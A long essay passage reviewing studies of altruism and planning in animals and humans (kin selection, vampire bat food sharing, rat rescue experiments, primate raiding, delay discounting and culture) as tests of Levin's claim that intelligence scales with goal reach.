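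Animals help non-relatives when the cue they use to identify kin is unreliable. In a six-year study of eastern grey kangaroos, about 3% of the young were adopted, compared with 0.2% of red squirrel litters. *Adoption in Eastern Grey Kangaroos* reports that the adoptive mothers were not closely related to the young they adopted, and that adoption did not improve the young's survival. The adoptions probably happen because kangaroo mothers are poor at recognising their own offspring.

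The ground squirrels also seem to give alarm calls without assessing who needs a warning. Breeding females with at least one close relative present when the predator appeared called 9 times out of 21, and those whose relatives were alive but elsewhere called 6 times out of 11. Sherman had too few cases to rule out a difference, but the females showed no sign of checking whether their relatives were present. If they simply tended to call while living near relatives, they would usually warn those relatives anyway.

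### Altruism without a brain

The slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum* spends most of its life as separate amoebae in the soil. When food runs out, 10,000 to 100,000 of them gather into a slug, crawl towards light and warmth, and form a stalk with a ball of spores on top. *Kin Discrimination Increases with Genetic Distance in a Social Amoeba* reports that 20 to 30% of the cells die to make the stalk, while the rest become spores.

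If all the cells are clones, r is 1 and it doesn't matter which of them die. Suppose 20 of 100 cells die to form the stalk and the other 80 become spores. Selection favors the stalk if it raises each spore's success by more than a quarter, because the 80 spores then leave more descendants than 100 would have left without a stalk. If the cells are not clones, a strain that contributes less than its share to the stalk can benefit from the deaths of other strains' cells.

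The amoebae limit this by sorting themselves. Each strain has its own versions of two surface proteins, TgrB1 and TgrC1, and cells stick together better when their versions match, according to *Search for MHC/TCR-Like Systems in Living Organisms*. The more two strains differ genetically, the more strongly their cells separate, so someone who saw only the results might think the amoebae were judging how closely they were related.

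Katoh-Kurasawa, Lehmann and Shaulsky (2024), in *The greenbeard gene tgrB1 regulates altruism and cheating in Dictyostelium discoideum*, found that altering one of the two genes changed which cells died. When they mixed normal cells with mutants in which *tgrB1* was permanently active, the mutants ended up in the stalk and the normal cells produced more spores. When the mutants lacked the gene instead, they produced more spores and the normal cells formed more of the stalk.

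An amoeba has no neurons, yet it will die to benefit thousands of others, and it largely limits this sacrifice to relatives. If concern is defined purely by behaviour, the amoeba's extends to more individuals than that of a ground squirrel warning her daughters. Even if the slug the amoebae form counts as a larger agent, like Levin's cells that build an organ, the sacrifice isn't evidence that the individual amoeba is intelligent.

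### The evolutionary reason and the animal's motive

Hamilton's rule explains why genes for helping relatives spread, but it doesn't describe what a helper wants. A parent who runs into a burning house for a child isn't calculating relatedness, and the parent's motive isn't selfish just because selection favoured such devotion. The slime mould is evidence that selection can also produce sacrifice without any motive.

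The tests that Bourke reviewed give another reason to distinguish the two. In two species of paper wasp, joining another female's nest satisfied the rule in small groups but not in larger ones, yet females joined both. If the wasps had been weighing the advantages and disadvantages of joining each group, they should have avoided the larger ones. They probably follow a rule of thumb that works well enough on average.

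To learn whether an animal has another's welfare as a goal in Levin's sense, an experimenter would have to test whether it adjusts its help to what the other needs. For example, the experimenter could show a female ground squirrel that all her relatives were safely underground before a predator appeared. If she still gave alarm calls, her goal would probably not be their safety. The ants that treat infected wounds more often than clean ones already pass a similar test, so passing would not be strong evidence of intelligence.

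### Killer whale mothers and grandmothers

Most animals help a particular relative for a season or a few years, but killer whales may do so for decades. Resident killer whales, which eat fish and live in the northeast Pacific, stay in their mother's group as adults. According to *The evolution of menopause in cetaceans and humans*, females stop breeding by age 48 but can live to 90. Elephants can breed into their 60s, and baleen whales into their 90s.

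Emma Foster and colleagues reported in 2012 that killer whales survived better while their mothers were alive, with a particularly strong effect for adult sons. Nattrass, Croft and colleagues found in *Postreproductive killer whale grandmothers improve the survival of their grandoffspring* (2019) that grandmothers that have stopped breeding also help their grandoffspring survive. Researchers can't remove mothers at random, so some of these effects might have another cause, such as a shortage of fish that kills a mother and weakens her son at the same time.

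This help doesn't necessarily explain why females stop breeding. *The role of menopause and reproductive senescence in a long-lived social mammal* (Ward, Parsons and colleagues, 2009) examined 30 years of killer whale records and found no strong support for the idea that menopause benefits older females. More recent work suggests that help alone isn't enough to explain why they stop. If a mother and her daughter both breed, their calves may compete for food, which could make it worthwhile for the older female to stop.

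A mother who helps a son into his thirties has a functional reach of decades, but if she only responds to his needs from day to day, her corrective reach is hours or days, like that of the cells that maintain a body. We can't tell from the survival records whether she anticipates anything further ahead. The animals identified as benefiting in these studies are her own offspring and their young, so her help lasts longer than a ground squirrel's but doesn't clearly extend beyond the family.

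A long life after breeding does not seem to depend on intelligence. Apart from humans, only killer whales, short-finned pilot whales, belugas and narwhals clearly have one, according to *Lack of intergenerational reproductive conflict, rather than lack of inclusive fitness benefits*. Short-finned pilot whales stop breeding by 36 and can live to 65, but long-finned pilot whales, in the same genus, have no such stage. The paper attributes its absence in long-finned pilot whales to a lack of reproductive conflict between generations, and holds that older females could still help their relatives.

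## Bats, rats, parrots and apes that help non-relatives

When a common vampire bat fails to find blood, its only food, a roost-mate that has fed may regurgitate part of its own meal for the hungry bat. The two are often mother and daughter, in which case Hamilton's rule explains the sharing. But vampire bats also feed unrelated bats, and rats, parrots and apes sometimes help unrelated companions too.

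An animal has a limited number of relatives, however intelligent it is, but it could help an almost unlimited number of non-relatives. If caring about a wide range of others depends on intelligence, the connection should be easiest to see in help for non-relatives.

### Two ways that helping a non-relative can pay

One way is reciprocity, in which an animal helps partners that help it in return and stops helping those that don't. Suppose that giving blood costs a well-fed bat c and benefits a hungry one b, and that the recipient returns the favour with probability w when the donor goes hungry. The donor gains on average if

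wb > c

This has the same form as Hamilton's rule, but the chance that the recipient returns the favor replaces relatedness. If the blood is worth five times as much to the hungry bat as to the donor, the donor benefits on average from giving it away as long as recipients return more than one gift in five.

The other way is interdependence, in which an animal has a stake in a companion's survival. If a bat's partner keeps it warm, the bat loses something when the partner starves. If that loss is a fraction s of the partner's own, feeding the partner benefits the bat when sb > c, even if the partner never feeds it in return. An experimenter could distinguish interdependence from reciprocity by preventing the partner from returning food. A reciprocating bat should then give less, but an interdependent one would have no reason to change.

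A bat need not plan weeks ahead to help another bat that may return the help weeks later. It could become attached to bats that groom and feed it, and feed those bats. This could work even if it discounted future meals as steeply as marmosets do, so that a meal next week was worth almost nothing to it today. Helping would then have a functional reach of weeks without any represented reach.

### What predicts who feeds whom

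In the wild, vampire bats mostly feed their relatives. *Does food sharing in vampire bats demonstrate reciprocity?* (Carter and Wilkinson, 2013) reviews 110 donations that Wilkinson observed in Costa Rica between 1978 and 1983. Mothers feeding their pups made up 70% of them. For 21 of the other donations, Wilkinson knew how closely the two bats were related and how often they roosted together. Sixteen of these went to close relatives and only one to a non-relative. All 21 were between bats that often shared a roost, so familiarity could also explain who was fed.

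In *Food sharing in vampire bats*, Carter and Wilkinson studied captive bats that had all lived together for years, to separate the effects of kinship from those of familiarity. Over two years, they repeatedly took away one of 20 bats, returned it hungry and recorded which bats fed it. How much food one bat gave another depended mostly on how much it had received from that bat, which was 8.5 times more important than relatedness. Unrelated bats made up 64% of the pairs that shared food, close to the 67% expected if the bats had ignored kinship. Donors started the feeding more often than recipients did, so they were probably not just giving in to pestering.

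The figure of 8.5 applies only to bats that are equally familiar and have no reason to fear helping. Carter, Wilkinson and Page (2017), in *Food-sharing vampire bats are more nepotistic under conditions of perceived risk*, put the hungry bat in a lit cage on the floor, so donors had to leave the dark roost to reach it. The bats then gave food less often, gave less of it and favoured relatives more.

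The bats seem to reciprocate loosely rather than meal for meal. About four partners fed each hungry bat, and the amount a bat gave a partner was only weakly correlated (0.28) with the amount it had last received from that partner. Giving and receiving balanced out mainly over long periods.

Feeding non-relatives may work as insurance for female vampire bats. *Social benefits of non-kin food sharing by female vampire bats* describes an experiment in which researchers stopped 14 females' usual donors, including ten close relatives, from feeding them. Females that had fed more non-relatives got more food from outside the family when they needed it, according to *Study shows vampire bats feed group mates to ensure others will feed* (2015).

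### How strangers become partners

In *Development of New Food-Sharing Relationships in Vampire Bats*, Carter, Farine and colleagues (2020) watched such partnerships form. They caught 19 adult females at one site in Panama and 8 at a distant one, introduced bats from the two sites to each other in pairs or groups of four, and later put all the bats together. Over 15 months, they ran 638 trials in which a hungry bat returned to its companions.

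Most of the new relationships stopped at grooming, which takes little effort. Among the wild-caught females, 78% of the possible new pairs groomed, but only 16% shared food. Bats with no familiar companion available formed new relationships much sooner. In the pairs and small groups, new partners first shared food after 18 days on average, compared with 232 days in the large group.

Grooming also predicted which strangers would share. If bat A groomed bat B more and more over the weeks, B was more likely to feed A later. The grooming increased until B first fed A and then levelled off. Thirteen pairs of former strangers fed each other, compared with about five expected by chance. The researchers interpret this as "raising the stakes", which means risking a little on a stranger and then more if the stranger responds. The first meetings seem to matter less, judging by the title of a follow-up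 on the same bats, *Long‐term cooperative relationships among vampire bats are not strongly predicted by their initial interactions*.

Nobody has yet run the decisive test of reciprocity, which is to prevent a bat from returning food and check whether its partner then gives less. *Game theory in biology*, a review of 50 years of research, cites the conclusion that firm evidence of reciprocity in animal societies is rare.

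Vampire bats offer some support for the claim about intelligence, because they have unusually large brains for bats. Carter and Wilkinson suggest that keeping up complex social bonds could help explain this. If so, large brains may result from having many partners to keep track of. Rats and mice are a useful comparison because they help strangers, though they have much less obvious need to keep track of anyone.

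### Rats that open the door

Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason (2011), in *Helping a cagemate in need*, shut a rat in a narrow plastic tube and let its cagemate roam outside. Only the free rat could open the tube's door, by tipping it over, and nobody had taught it how. After one session a day for 12 days, 23 of 30 free rats were reliably opening the door within minutes. Only 5 of 40 control rats did so. Their tubes were empty or held a toy, and some of the rats with empty tubes had another rat behind a screen.

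In another test, nine rats could each open two tubes, one holding a cagemate and the other holding five chocolate chips. They opened both about equally fast. The rats could have eaten all the chocolate before freeing their cagemates, but on average they ate 3.5 chips and left the rest for them. Rats tested with a chocolate tube and an empty one ate 4.8 chips.

Ben-Ami Bartal and her colleagues conclude that the rats act to end distress, "either their own or that of the trapped rat". Their experiment doesn't rule out a selfish motive, since a rat could free the other to relieve its own distress without caring about the trapped rat.

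Whom a rat frees depends on which rats it has lived with. Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues (2014), in *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience*, used albino rats of the Sprague-Dawley strain as helpers, and trapped either other albinos or black-and-white rats of the Long-Evans strain:

| Trapped rat | The free albino's experience | Rats that learned to free it |
|---|---|---|
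| Albino cagemate | Had lived with it | 6 of 8 |
| Albino stranger | Had lived with albinos | 10 of 12 |
| Black-and-white cagemate | Had lived with it for two weeks | 5 of 7 |
| Black-and-white stranger | Had never lived with that strain | 4 of 16 |
| Black-and-white stranger | Had lived with one other rat of that strain | 8 of 12 |
| Albino stranger | Had grown up among black-and-white rats | 1 of 8 |
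| Black-and-white stranger | Had grown up among black-and-white rats | 5 of 8 |

The groups are small, and the fostered rats were more anxious than the others. Still, living with one black-and-white rat for two weeks seems to have led albino rats to help other rats of that strain. Their intelligence can hardly have changed in that time. Age may matter too. *In search of prosociality in rodents*, a 2024 review, reports that adult rats favoured their own group in one study but adolescents did not. If that is right, rats may care about a narrower group as they grow up.

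### Do the rats just want company?

Opening the door also gives the free rat somebody to play with. The 2011 experiment controlled for this by letting the trapped rat escape only into a separate arena. Nine rats kept opening the door for weeks, even though they couldn't meet the rat they released. But all nine had first spent 12 days opening the door and being reunited with their cagemates, so they might have been repeating a habit they learned when opening it brought them company.

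Silberberg, Allouch and Sandfort therefore started some rats on the version in which releasing a companion did not reunite the two (*Desire for social contact, not empathy, may explain “rescue” behavior in rats*, 2014). These rats did not learn to release their companions. Rats that had already learned to touch the door kept touching it even when this no longer freed anyone, and the trapped rats often went back into the tube. In Levin's terms, a rat whose goal was to free another should have noticed that touching the door no longer worked.

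Silberberg's group has since questioned whether the tube is unpleasant. In Nugroho, Kusrohmaniah and colleagues (2024), *No evidence tube entrapment distresses rodents in typical empathy tests*, hamsters that had been locked in a tube kept entering it when it was open. Rats may feel differently about tubes, though. Heslin and Brown (2021) tried to separate helping from seeking company and found that rats did not prefer to help.

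Defenders of the empathy explanation cite a drug experiment, *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats*. Rats given an anti-anxiety drug still opened a tube to get chocolate, but not to free a trapped cagemate. This is hard to explain if a cagemate is just another reward, unless the drug also reduces the desire for company. The result fits the idea that the free rat has to be upset before it will help, but this would also be true if it helps in order to calm itself.

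In *Female rats release a trapped cagemate following shaping of the door opening response*, Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019) trained rats to open the door before testing them. The rats then opened it more often for a cagemate than for an empty tube, but less often than for food. So a trapped companion matters to a rat, though perhaps less than the chocolate test suggested. It is still unclear whether the rat cares about the companion's welfare.

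The evidence that rats respond to need is better when the help is food. According to *The smell of hunger*, Norway rats more readily provide food for a partner that smells hungry. They adjust their help to what the other needs, as ants do when they treat infected wounds, but they could do this simply by responding to an odour.

### Mice and unconscious companions

In 2025 three research groups reported that mice do something that looks like first aid. *Reviving-like prosocial behavior in response to unconscious or dead conspecifics in rodents* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes mice that first sniffed and groomed an anaesthetised companion, then bit its mouth and pulled its tongue. They stopped when it began to move. According to ScienceAlert, they pulled the tongue out of the mouth in half of all cases. When researchers put an object in the unconscious mouse's mouth, the other mouse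 usually removed it.

The treatment speeds recovery. In *Rescue-like behavior in a bystander mouse toward anesthetized conspecifics promotes arousal*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that anaesthetised mice woke sooner with a companion than alone. Other anaesthetised mice woke sooner when the researchers pinched their tongues, but not when they pinched a paw or the back. In the third study, *A neural basis for prosocial behavior toward unresponsive individuals*, Sun, Wu and Hong also report that grooming around the face and mouth sped up recovery.

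But a useful effect is no evidence that the mice intend to revive anyone. Arakawa (2025) noticed in *Interpreting mouse's intention from analysis of prosocial behavior* that the unconscious and dead mice in the first study lay on their backs, while the sleeping mice, which their companions mostly left alone, lay on their bellies. Mice rarely lie on their backs, so the posture and the open mouth could have set off ordinary grooming. Researchers could easily check this by laying an unconscious mouse on its belly. Peggy Mason, who co-wrote the rat studies, also rejects the rescue explanation. She told Scientific American that an unresponsive companion disturbs the mice, but that they are investigating it out of curiosity.

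The findings also differ on which companions receive this behaviour. Sun and Zhang's team saw it with dead mice, but Cao's team saw it only with living ones. In Sun and Zhang's study, mice showed it more with familiar partners, though females sometimes showed it with strangers. In Cao's study, males treated strangers and cagemates alike, while females did less for strangers. It is too early to say how far this behaviour extends beyond familiar mice.

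Care for adults may have developed out of care for the young. UCLA Health describes a 2026 experiment in which mice that spent more time looking after pups also spent more time comforting stressed adults. When the researchers silenced neurons that had been active while the mice were with pups, the mice helped stressed adults less. Evolution could have led mice to care for more individuals by letting more of them trigger an existing response, without making mice better at solving problems.

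### Parrots and ravens with tokens to spare

Giving tasks test whether an animal will provide food for a partner when it gets nothing itself. In 2020 Désirée Brucks and Auguste von Bayern taught eight African grey parrots and six blue-headed macaws to exchange metal rings for food. They then put two birds side by side, one with rings but no opening to trade them through, and the other with an opening but no rings.

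Seven of the eight grey parrots passed a ring to their neighbour in their very first trial, before they had any reason to expect that the roles would later be reversed. They passed more rings when the neighbour could trade them than when it couldn't, so they weren't just playing. The macaws rarely passed any. The design rules out an immediate reward as the motive, and the first trials make a learned exchange of favours unlikely, but a bird might still have helped a friend because it stood to benefit from the friendship later.

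Both species had learned to trade, and nothing suggests a gap in intelligence large enough to explain the difference in their behaviour. Brucks and von Bayern suggest that it comes from social life instead. African greys live in large flocks with changing membership, where a bird may benefit from helping many others, while blue-headed macaws usually live in small groups.

Ravens are an even clearer case of ability without generosity. They equalled great apes at saving tools and did better at bartering. But in a 2015 study, Jorg Massen and his colleagues gave young ravens tokens that only a neighbour could exchange for food, and the ravens generally kept them or left them lying. Another team had earlier found that ravens were indifferent to whether a partner got food. These results don't show that ravens never help, but if planning ahead and concern for others increased together, ravens should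 have been among the better givers.

### Chimpanzees that help but don't give

Joan Silk and her colleagues reported in 2005 that chimpanzees were indifferent to whether a partner got food. A chimpanzee could pull either of two handles. Both brought it the same food, but one also delivered food to the opposite side, where another chimpanzee sometimes sat. Although the animals had lived together for years, they chose the handle that delivered food to both sides no more often when a partner was there than when the opposite side was empty.

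A year later, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found that three young chimpanzees raised by people handed their caretaker an object she was reaching for, without a reward. Unlike 18-month-old children, they did not reliably help with more complicated problems, such as getting something out of a closed box. People had long fed the chimpanzees, so past rewards could explain some of their helping.

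Shinya Yamamoto and his colleagues (2012) tested how chimpanzees help each other. One of five chimpanzees had a tray of seven objects, and its partner next door needed either a stick or a straw to get juice. When the helper could see its partner's problem, it usually offered the right tool. When a panel blocked the view, it still handed objects over but no longer chose well. This is good evidence that the chimpanzees understood what their partners needed. However, they mostly waited for the partner to hold out a hand before helping. The partners were also their own mothers or offspring, so kin selection could explain why they helped.

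The results conflict less than they seem to, because the tasks differed. In Silk's task, the chimpanzee had its own food to think about and could easily overlook its partner's need. A reaching hand makes the need obvious. Victoria Horner and her colleagues (2011) used tokens instead of handles, and seven female chimpanzees were more likely than chance to choose the option that also fed their partner. They chose it less often when the partner pestered them. The same species can look indifferent or helpful depending on the task, much as people looked impatient when the reward was raisins and patient when it was money.

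### Beyond the group: chimpanzees and bonobos

These chimpanzees were all helping animals they knew, but wild chimpanzees treat outsiders very differently. Males patrol the edges of their territory in silence and may kill a lone neighbour if they find one. Michael Wilson and his colleagues (2014) counted 152 killings that observers had seen, inferred or suspected in records from 18 chimpanzee communities. Records from four bonobo communities included one suspected killing.

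The raids can benefit the raiders' group. At Ngogo in Uganda, researchers attributed 21 killings to one community over ten years, after which it expanded its territory by 22%. In 2025 Brian Wood and his colleagues reported that the community's females gave birth to 15 infants in the three years before the expansion and 37 in the three years after. The share of infants that died before age three fell from 41% to 8%. Other changes in those years could have contributed. The raids therefore have a functional reach of years, but the males need not have foreseen any of these benefits and may have had no goal beyond the attack.

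Having lived together doesn't guarantee safety either. The Ngogo community later split in two, and Aaron Sandel and David Watts described in 2021 how males from one side killed a young male from the other, even though he was a former companion. Rats, by contrast, helped strangers that resembled a former cagemate.

Neighbouring groups of bonobos, the chimpanzee's closest relatives, sometimes travel and feed together for days. Liran Samuni and Martin Surbeck (2023) studied two groups at Kokolopori in the Democratic Republic of Congo for two years. Bonobos from different groups groomed each other, shared food and formed alliances, and kinship did not explain this cooperation. The helpers often got nothing back at the time. The bonobos that cooperated most within their own group also cooperated most with the other group, and they chose partners there that were also cooperative. This selectivity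 resembles reciprocity or a choice of good partners more than general goodwill, though two groups at one site may not be typical.

Intelligence probably doesn't explain the contrast between chimpanzees and bonobos. Their brains are similar in size, and in tests by Esther Herrmann and her colleagues, chimpanzees did better with tools and bonobos did better on some social problems. The risk of attacking is a more promising explanation. Chimpanzee raiders typically outnumber their victims by about eight to one, so they seldom get hurt. Bonobos seem to have a steadier food supply and to travel in larger parties, so a lone victim is harder to find. Female bonobos also form alliances that limit what males can do, and a male may gain little by driving away neighbours that include possible mates.

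Maud Mouginot and her colleagues (2024) found that male bonobos were aggressive towards other males more often than male chimpanzees were, though they rarely attacked in groups. If the usual explanation for bonobos' tolerance of their neighbours is right, chimpanzees living where food is plentiful and raids are risky should also become more tolerant over many generations, without becoming any more intelligent.

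## How far ahead humans plan

A woman of seventy plants walnut trees so that her grandchildren can sell the timber. When she hears that a reservoir will flood the field in forty years, she plants the rest on higher ground. Her corrective reach is at least forty years and probably extends beyond her death. Brea's simulated jay learns where to cache from what it finds when it returns, but the woman won't live to see how her trees turn out, so she has to represent a future she will have no part in. No animal in the experiments on caching, tool-saving or migration has done anything comparable.

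Human plans also contain many nested steps. Someone who wants to be a surgeon may spend tonight revising for an exam she must pass to get into medical school. By comparison, a chimpanzee that brings a stick and a stem to an underground termite nest is preparing for two steps. People also prepare for several possible futures at once, as when they buy insurance against a fire they don't expect.

Children develop these abilities gradually. Four-year-olds pass the forked-tube test, which two-year-olds fail, but children under five still choose at random between two rewarded tools. Latham and colleagues describe a sequence that the philosopher John Campbell proposed and later psychological work supports. Children first learn the order of events in a routine, such as bath, pyjamas and story. Later they sort events into past and future. Finally they acquire a timeline that doesn't depend on particular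 events, which lets them think about the year 2150 without knowing anything that will happen in it. A four-year-old may know roughly how long ago each of two events happened without knowing which came first.

### A difference in kind or in degree?

Suddendorf and Corballis made the best-known case that human foresight differs in kind from that of other animals. In 2007 they compared imagining the future to putting on a play. The stage is working memory, which holds a scene in mind, and the playwright is the ability to combine familiar elements into new scenes. The actors depend on some understanding of oneself and other minds, and the director judges how plausible the scene is. They argued that other animals lack at least some of these abilities and so can't invent and compare an unlimited range of futures.

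According to Latham and colleagues, Corballis later changed his mind and came to think that mental time travel is much older than language, which may have evolved partly to let people share what they had imagined. Recordings from rodents' brains give this view some support. *Time in mind* describes cells in the hippocampus that each respond to a particular place. Just before an animal sets off towards a remembered goal, these cells can fire in sequences that trace possible routes. This is good evidence of represented reach, though only over the short distances of a laboratory maze.

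A rat that rehearses a few routes through a familiar maze is still doing much less than the woman with the walnut trees, who can picture a field under water that hasn't arrived yet and the people who would have owned it. No experiment has settled whether this difference is one of degree or of kind. She may be able to do this because she has more memory and better control over it, which would make the difference one of degree, though with very large effects. It would be a difference in kind if she needs a separate ability to nest one thought inside another, as sentences do with clauses.

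The answer also depends on what counts as mental time travel. Latham and colleagues favour a liberal definition, under which an animal needs only one of several ways of representing when something happens, along with the other necessary abilities. A definition that required representing a full timeline would probably exclude young children as well as most animals.

On either view, humans seem to have the longest represented reach and the greatest intelligence. This fits Levin's claim, but humans are a single case, and language could explain both traits.

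### Do more intelligent people wait longer?

Comparing people with one another avoids confounding from differences between species, and psychologists have good tests of human intelligence. But psychologists rarely measure directly how far ahead people plan, so most of the evidence is about delay discounting, the tendency to value a reward less the longer one has to wait for it.

Shamosh and Gray (2008), in *Delay discounting and intelligence*, combined 24 studies and found an average correlation of −0.23 between intelligence and discounting. More intelligent people tended to discount the future less, as the claim predicts, but intelligence accounts for only about 5% of the variation in discounting (0.23 squared is about 0.05). If both traits follow a bell curve, the more intelligent of two randomly chosen people has about a 57% chance of being the more patient one.

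Later estimates are similar. *Individual Differences in Intertemporal Choice* (Keidel, Rramani and colleagues, 2021) cites large studies with correlations between 0.17 and 0.31 in size, or about 3% to 10% of the variation. Imprecise measurement hides part of the link, because when people take a discounting test twice, their two sets of answers correlate at between 0.5 and 0.8. Even at 0.5, correcting for this imprecision would raise Shamosh and Gray's figure only to 0.23/√0.5, or about 0.33, which is 11% of the variation.

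The link may also be weaker when choices have consequences. Bortolotti, Meyer and colleagues (2021) gave 107 adults in Tbilisi both hypothetical choices and choices for real money, and cognitive ability was less closely related to patience when the money was real. They suggest that people think harder about real money, which reduces the advantage of those who are better at thinking. Shamosh and Gray found a weaker link in studies where chance decided whether a choice would be paid, but not in studies that always paid.

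Working memory may explain some of the link between intelligence and discounting. In a brain-scanning study that Keidel and colleagues describe, activity in part of the prefrontal cortex during working-memory tasks partly accounted for the link. In another study, of 99 people, intelligence no longer predicted discounting once the researchers took into account executive function (the ability to control one's own thoughts and actions) and how inclined people were to think about the future. Intelligent people may wait longer partly because they are better at keeping a distant reward in mind when tempted by a nearer one.

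Having a vivid imagination doesn't seem to make people more patient. Among 154 people, those with more vivid mental imagery discounted future rewards more steeply, with a correlation of 0.25, and in a smaller experiment four weeks of visualisation training slightly increased discounting. Perhaps these people imagined the immediate reward just as vividly as the later one. Other experiments have made people more patient by prompting them to imagine particular future events, so the effect may depend on what they picture.

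### Patience in 76 countries

For *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (2018), Falk, Becker and colleagues surveyed 80,000 people in 76 countries, which contain about 90% of the world's population. Each person made five hypothetical choices between a fixed payment today and a larger one in 12 months. If they chose the money today, the next question offered more for waiting, and if they chose to wait, it offered less. The five answers have 32 possible combinations, enough to estimate fairly closely how large the later payment had to be for the person to wait. The researchers scaled the amounts to local incomes and asked people to assume there would be no inflation. They combined the result with people's own ratings of how willing they were to wait.

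The ten most patient countries were all in Western Europe or the English-speaking world. But differences between countries accounted for only 13.5% of the variation in patience, and the rest was among people in the same country. Errors in individual answers make the share between countries look smaller than it is, though Falk's team are confident that the true share is below half.

People who rated themselves better at maths were more patient in almost every country, but moving from the bottom to the top of the 11-point scale was associated with an increase in patience of only about 0.28 standard deviations. Falk and colleagues didn't use these ratings to compare countries, because people in different places may use the scale differently. So their survey can't show whether intelligence explains why some countries are more patient than others.

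A country's income is more closely related to its people's average patience than to their trust in others. Patience accounted for 39% of the variation in income per head (on a logarithmic scale), compared with 8% for trust, and trust had no clear effect once the researchers took patience into account. The weak result for trust is a little surprising, because a promise of money in a year is worth less to someone who doubts that it will arrive. However, the trust question asked whether other people have only the best intentions, and a person might doubt that but still trust a bank to pay.

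In *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022) asked 13,629 people in 61 countries about similar choices. Participants in the United States first chose between $500 now and $550 in a year, and those who took the $500 were then offered up to $750 for waiting. The researchers combined answers about gains and payments into a score from 0 to 19, with higher scores for steeper discounting. National averages ranged from 7.1 in Japan to 14.1 in Argentina. People discounted more steeply in poorer and more unequal countries, and especially where inflation was extremely high. People's income relative to the national median made no clear difference to their scores, although those with more savings and other financial assets generally discounted less.

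Inflation can make these scores a misleading measure of how far ahead people look. If prices rise by 50% in a year, $550 at the end of it will buy only what $367 buys today. Someone who takes $500 now because she expects this is looking a year ahead, but the test records her as impatient.

A sudden loss of income may also make people less patient. *Adapting temporal preference to scarcity* reports a survey of 1,145 Americans in late March 2020, when the pandemic had just begun to affect their earnings. Those who reported a greater effect on their income discounted future rewards more steeply. Their intelligence is very unlikely to have fallen in a few weeks, though people who already discounted steeply might have had less secure jobs.

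Not every survey finds that economic conditions matter. *Cultural Differences in Investing in Others and in the Future* reports a survey of students in 45 countries, in which discounting had little or no relation to income or inflation but did vary with cultural attitudes to time. The students outside the West were studying economics or business, so they may not have been typical of their countries. In Falk's data, patience was higher in countries with more Protestants (a correlation of 0.45) and in those where people can use the present tense to talk about the future (0.32). These correlations are hard to interpret because neighbouring countries often share a religion, related languages and much of their history.

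### Steps ahead and years ahead

Patience is also different from depth of search, which is the number of steps a person considers before acting. A chess player imagines a move, the opponent's possible replies and her own responses, and then judges the resulting positions. A game may take only ten minutes, so she can look many steps ahead without looking far into the future. Someone who plants a walnut tree may be looking fifty years ahead, but the plan has only one step.

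*Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* describes phone puzzles that make planning depth easy to see. The player traces a path through a grid to collect every gem without visiting any point twice. Going to the nearest gem each time solves some puzzles. In others, as with Levin's dog at the fence, it leads to a dead end, and the player has to plan up to eight gems ahead.

Bas van Opheusden and his colleagues reported in 2023 that stronger players of a four-in-a-row game on a 36-square board plan more moves ahead. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* uses their data to model a practised player, who searches about five moves deep. There are 36 × 35 × 34 × 33 × 32, or about 45 million, ways to play the first five moves. The model expands the search only 636 times per move, so it has to follow promising lines and ignore nearly all the others.

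Knowing what to ignore comes largely from practice. *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players* describes the theory that chess experts, over thousands of hours, memorize familiar arrangements of pieces and the moves that usually suit them. A player who looks far ahead in one game may therefore have more experience of it rather than greater general intelligence.

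Still, depth, the number of steps planned ahead, fits the argument for Levin's claim better than time does. An agent avoids dead ends by looking enough steps ahead, however long each step takes. Chis-Ciure and Levin's horizon H is also measured in steps, whereas the comparison of a dog's two weeks with a human lifetime is about time.

### What culture contributes

People need general knowledge to imagine the future. Patients with semantic dementia lose much of their knowledge of what things are and how events usually go, but keep fairly good memories of recent experiences. According to *Time in mind*, the futures they describe are fragmented and implausible. Most people get much of their general knowledge from others, for example what a pension is or how long a walnut tree takes to grow.

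Culture also gives people tools for acting on distant goals. A calendar gives every future year a number, and writing preserves instructions after their author dies. Stored food or money makes it safer to wait and gives people something to leave behind. The woman's plan relies on inheritance laws, since her grandchildren can sell the timber only if other people accept that it belongs to them.

Cologne Cathedral shows how far such arrangements can extend a goal. Builders began it in 1248, stopped around 1560 and finished it in 1880, following the medieval design. A mason in 1248 could do his job by cutting the next stone correctly, much as a honeybee can gather nectar without considering the winter. But unlike the bees, the builders had a drawing of the finished west front. Their successors could use it to resume work toward the same goal after an interruption of almost three centuries, longer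 than any individual could have kept correcting the work toward that goal.

This suggests an argument against Levin's claim. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and no known change in the human brain since then could explain why people began making plans meant to bind people centuries later. If horizons lengthened while brains stayed the same, a longer horizon doesn't require greater intelligence. The history is uncertain, though, because people without writing leave few records of their plans. Tens of thousands of years before writing, some people buried their dead with tools and ornaments, perhaps for use in an afterlife, so they may already have had goals that extended beyond death.

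A defender of Levin's claim can reply that humans always had the capacity and that culture gave them ways to use it, since the claim is about the largest goals an agent *can* pursue. Children from any society can learn to use a calendar, but apes raised among people and their calendars have shown no sign of using them to plan. This is a good reason to think humans have a capacity other apes lack.

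But if horizons depend this much on culture, how far ahead people actually plan is a poor measure of that capacity. Two people with equally good brains could have horizons that differ by centuries because only one of them lives in a society with archives and courts. A defender could instead treat the whole society as the agent, as Levin does with a colony. The society's intelligence should then grow with the horizon, and tests of individual people would not measure it.

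## Whom humans care about: group loyalty and insensitivity to numbers

Someone in Norway can pay for a vaccine in Malawi, and some people give a kidney to a stranger. No other animal is known to help across such distances, so humans seem to care about the widest range of others, as well as planning furthest ahead. But most people help their own group much more readily than outsiders, and they may offer about as much money to save 2,000 animals as to save 200,000.

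Researchers call the first of these habits parochial altruism, which means making sacrifices to help one's own group while being indifferent or hostile to outsiders. Chimpanzees that share food within their group and kill members of neighbouring groups are an extreme example. Economists can measure parochial altruism in humans using money.

### A sharing game in Papua New Guinea

In 2006 Helen Bernhard, Urs Fischbacher and Ernst Fehr reported an experiment with two clans in Papua New Guinea, the Wolimbka and the Ngenika. Three people took part in each game. Player A received 10 kina, a good day's wages according to *Beware of the Others?* (2006), and could give any of it to player B. Player C received 5 kina and could spend up to 2 of them on punishing A. Each kina C spent took 3 from A. If A gave B 3 kina and kept 7, and C then spent 2, A went home with 1 kina and B and C with 3 each.

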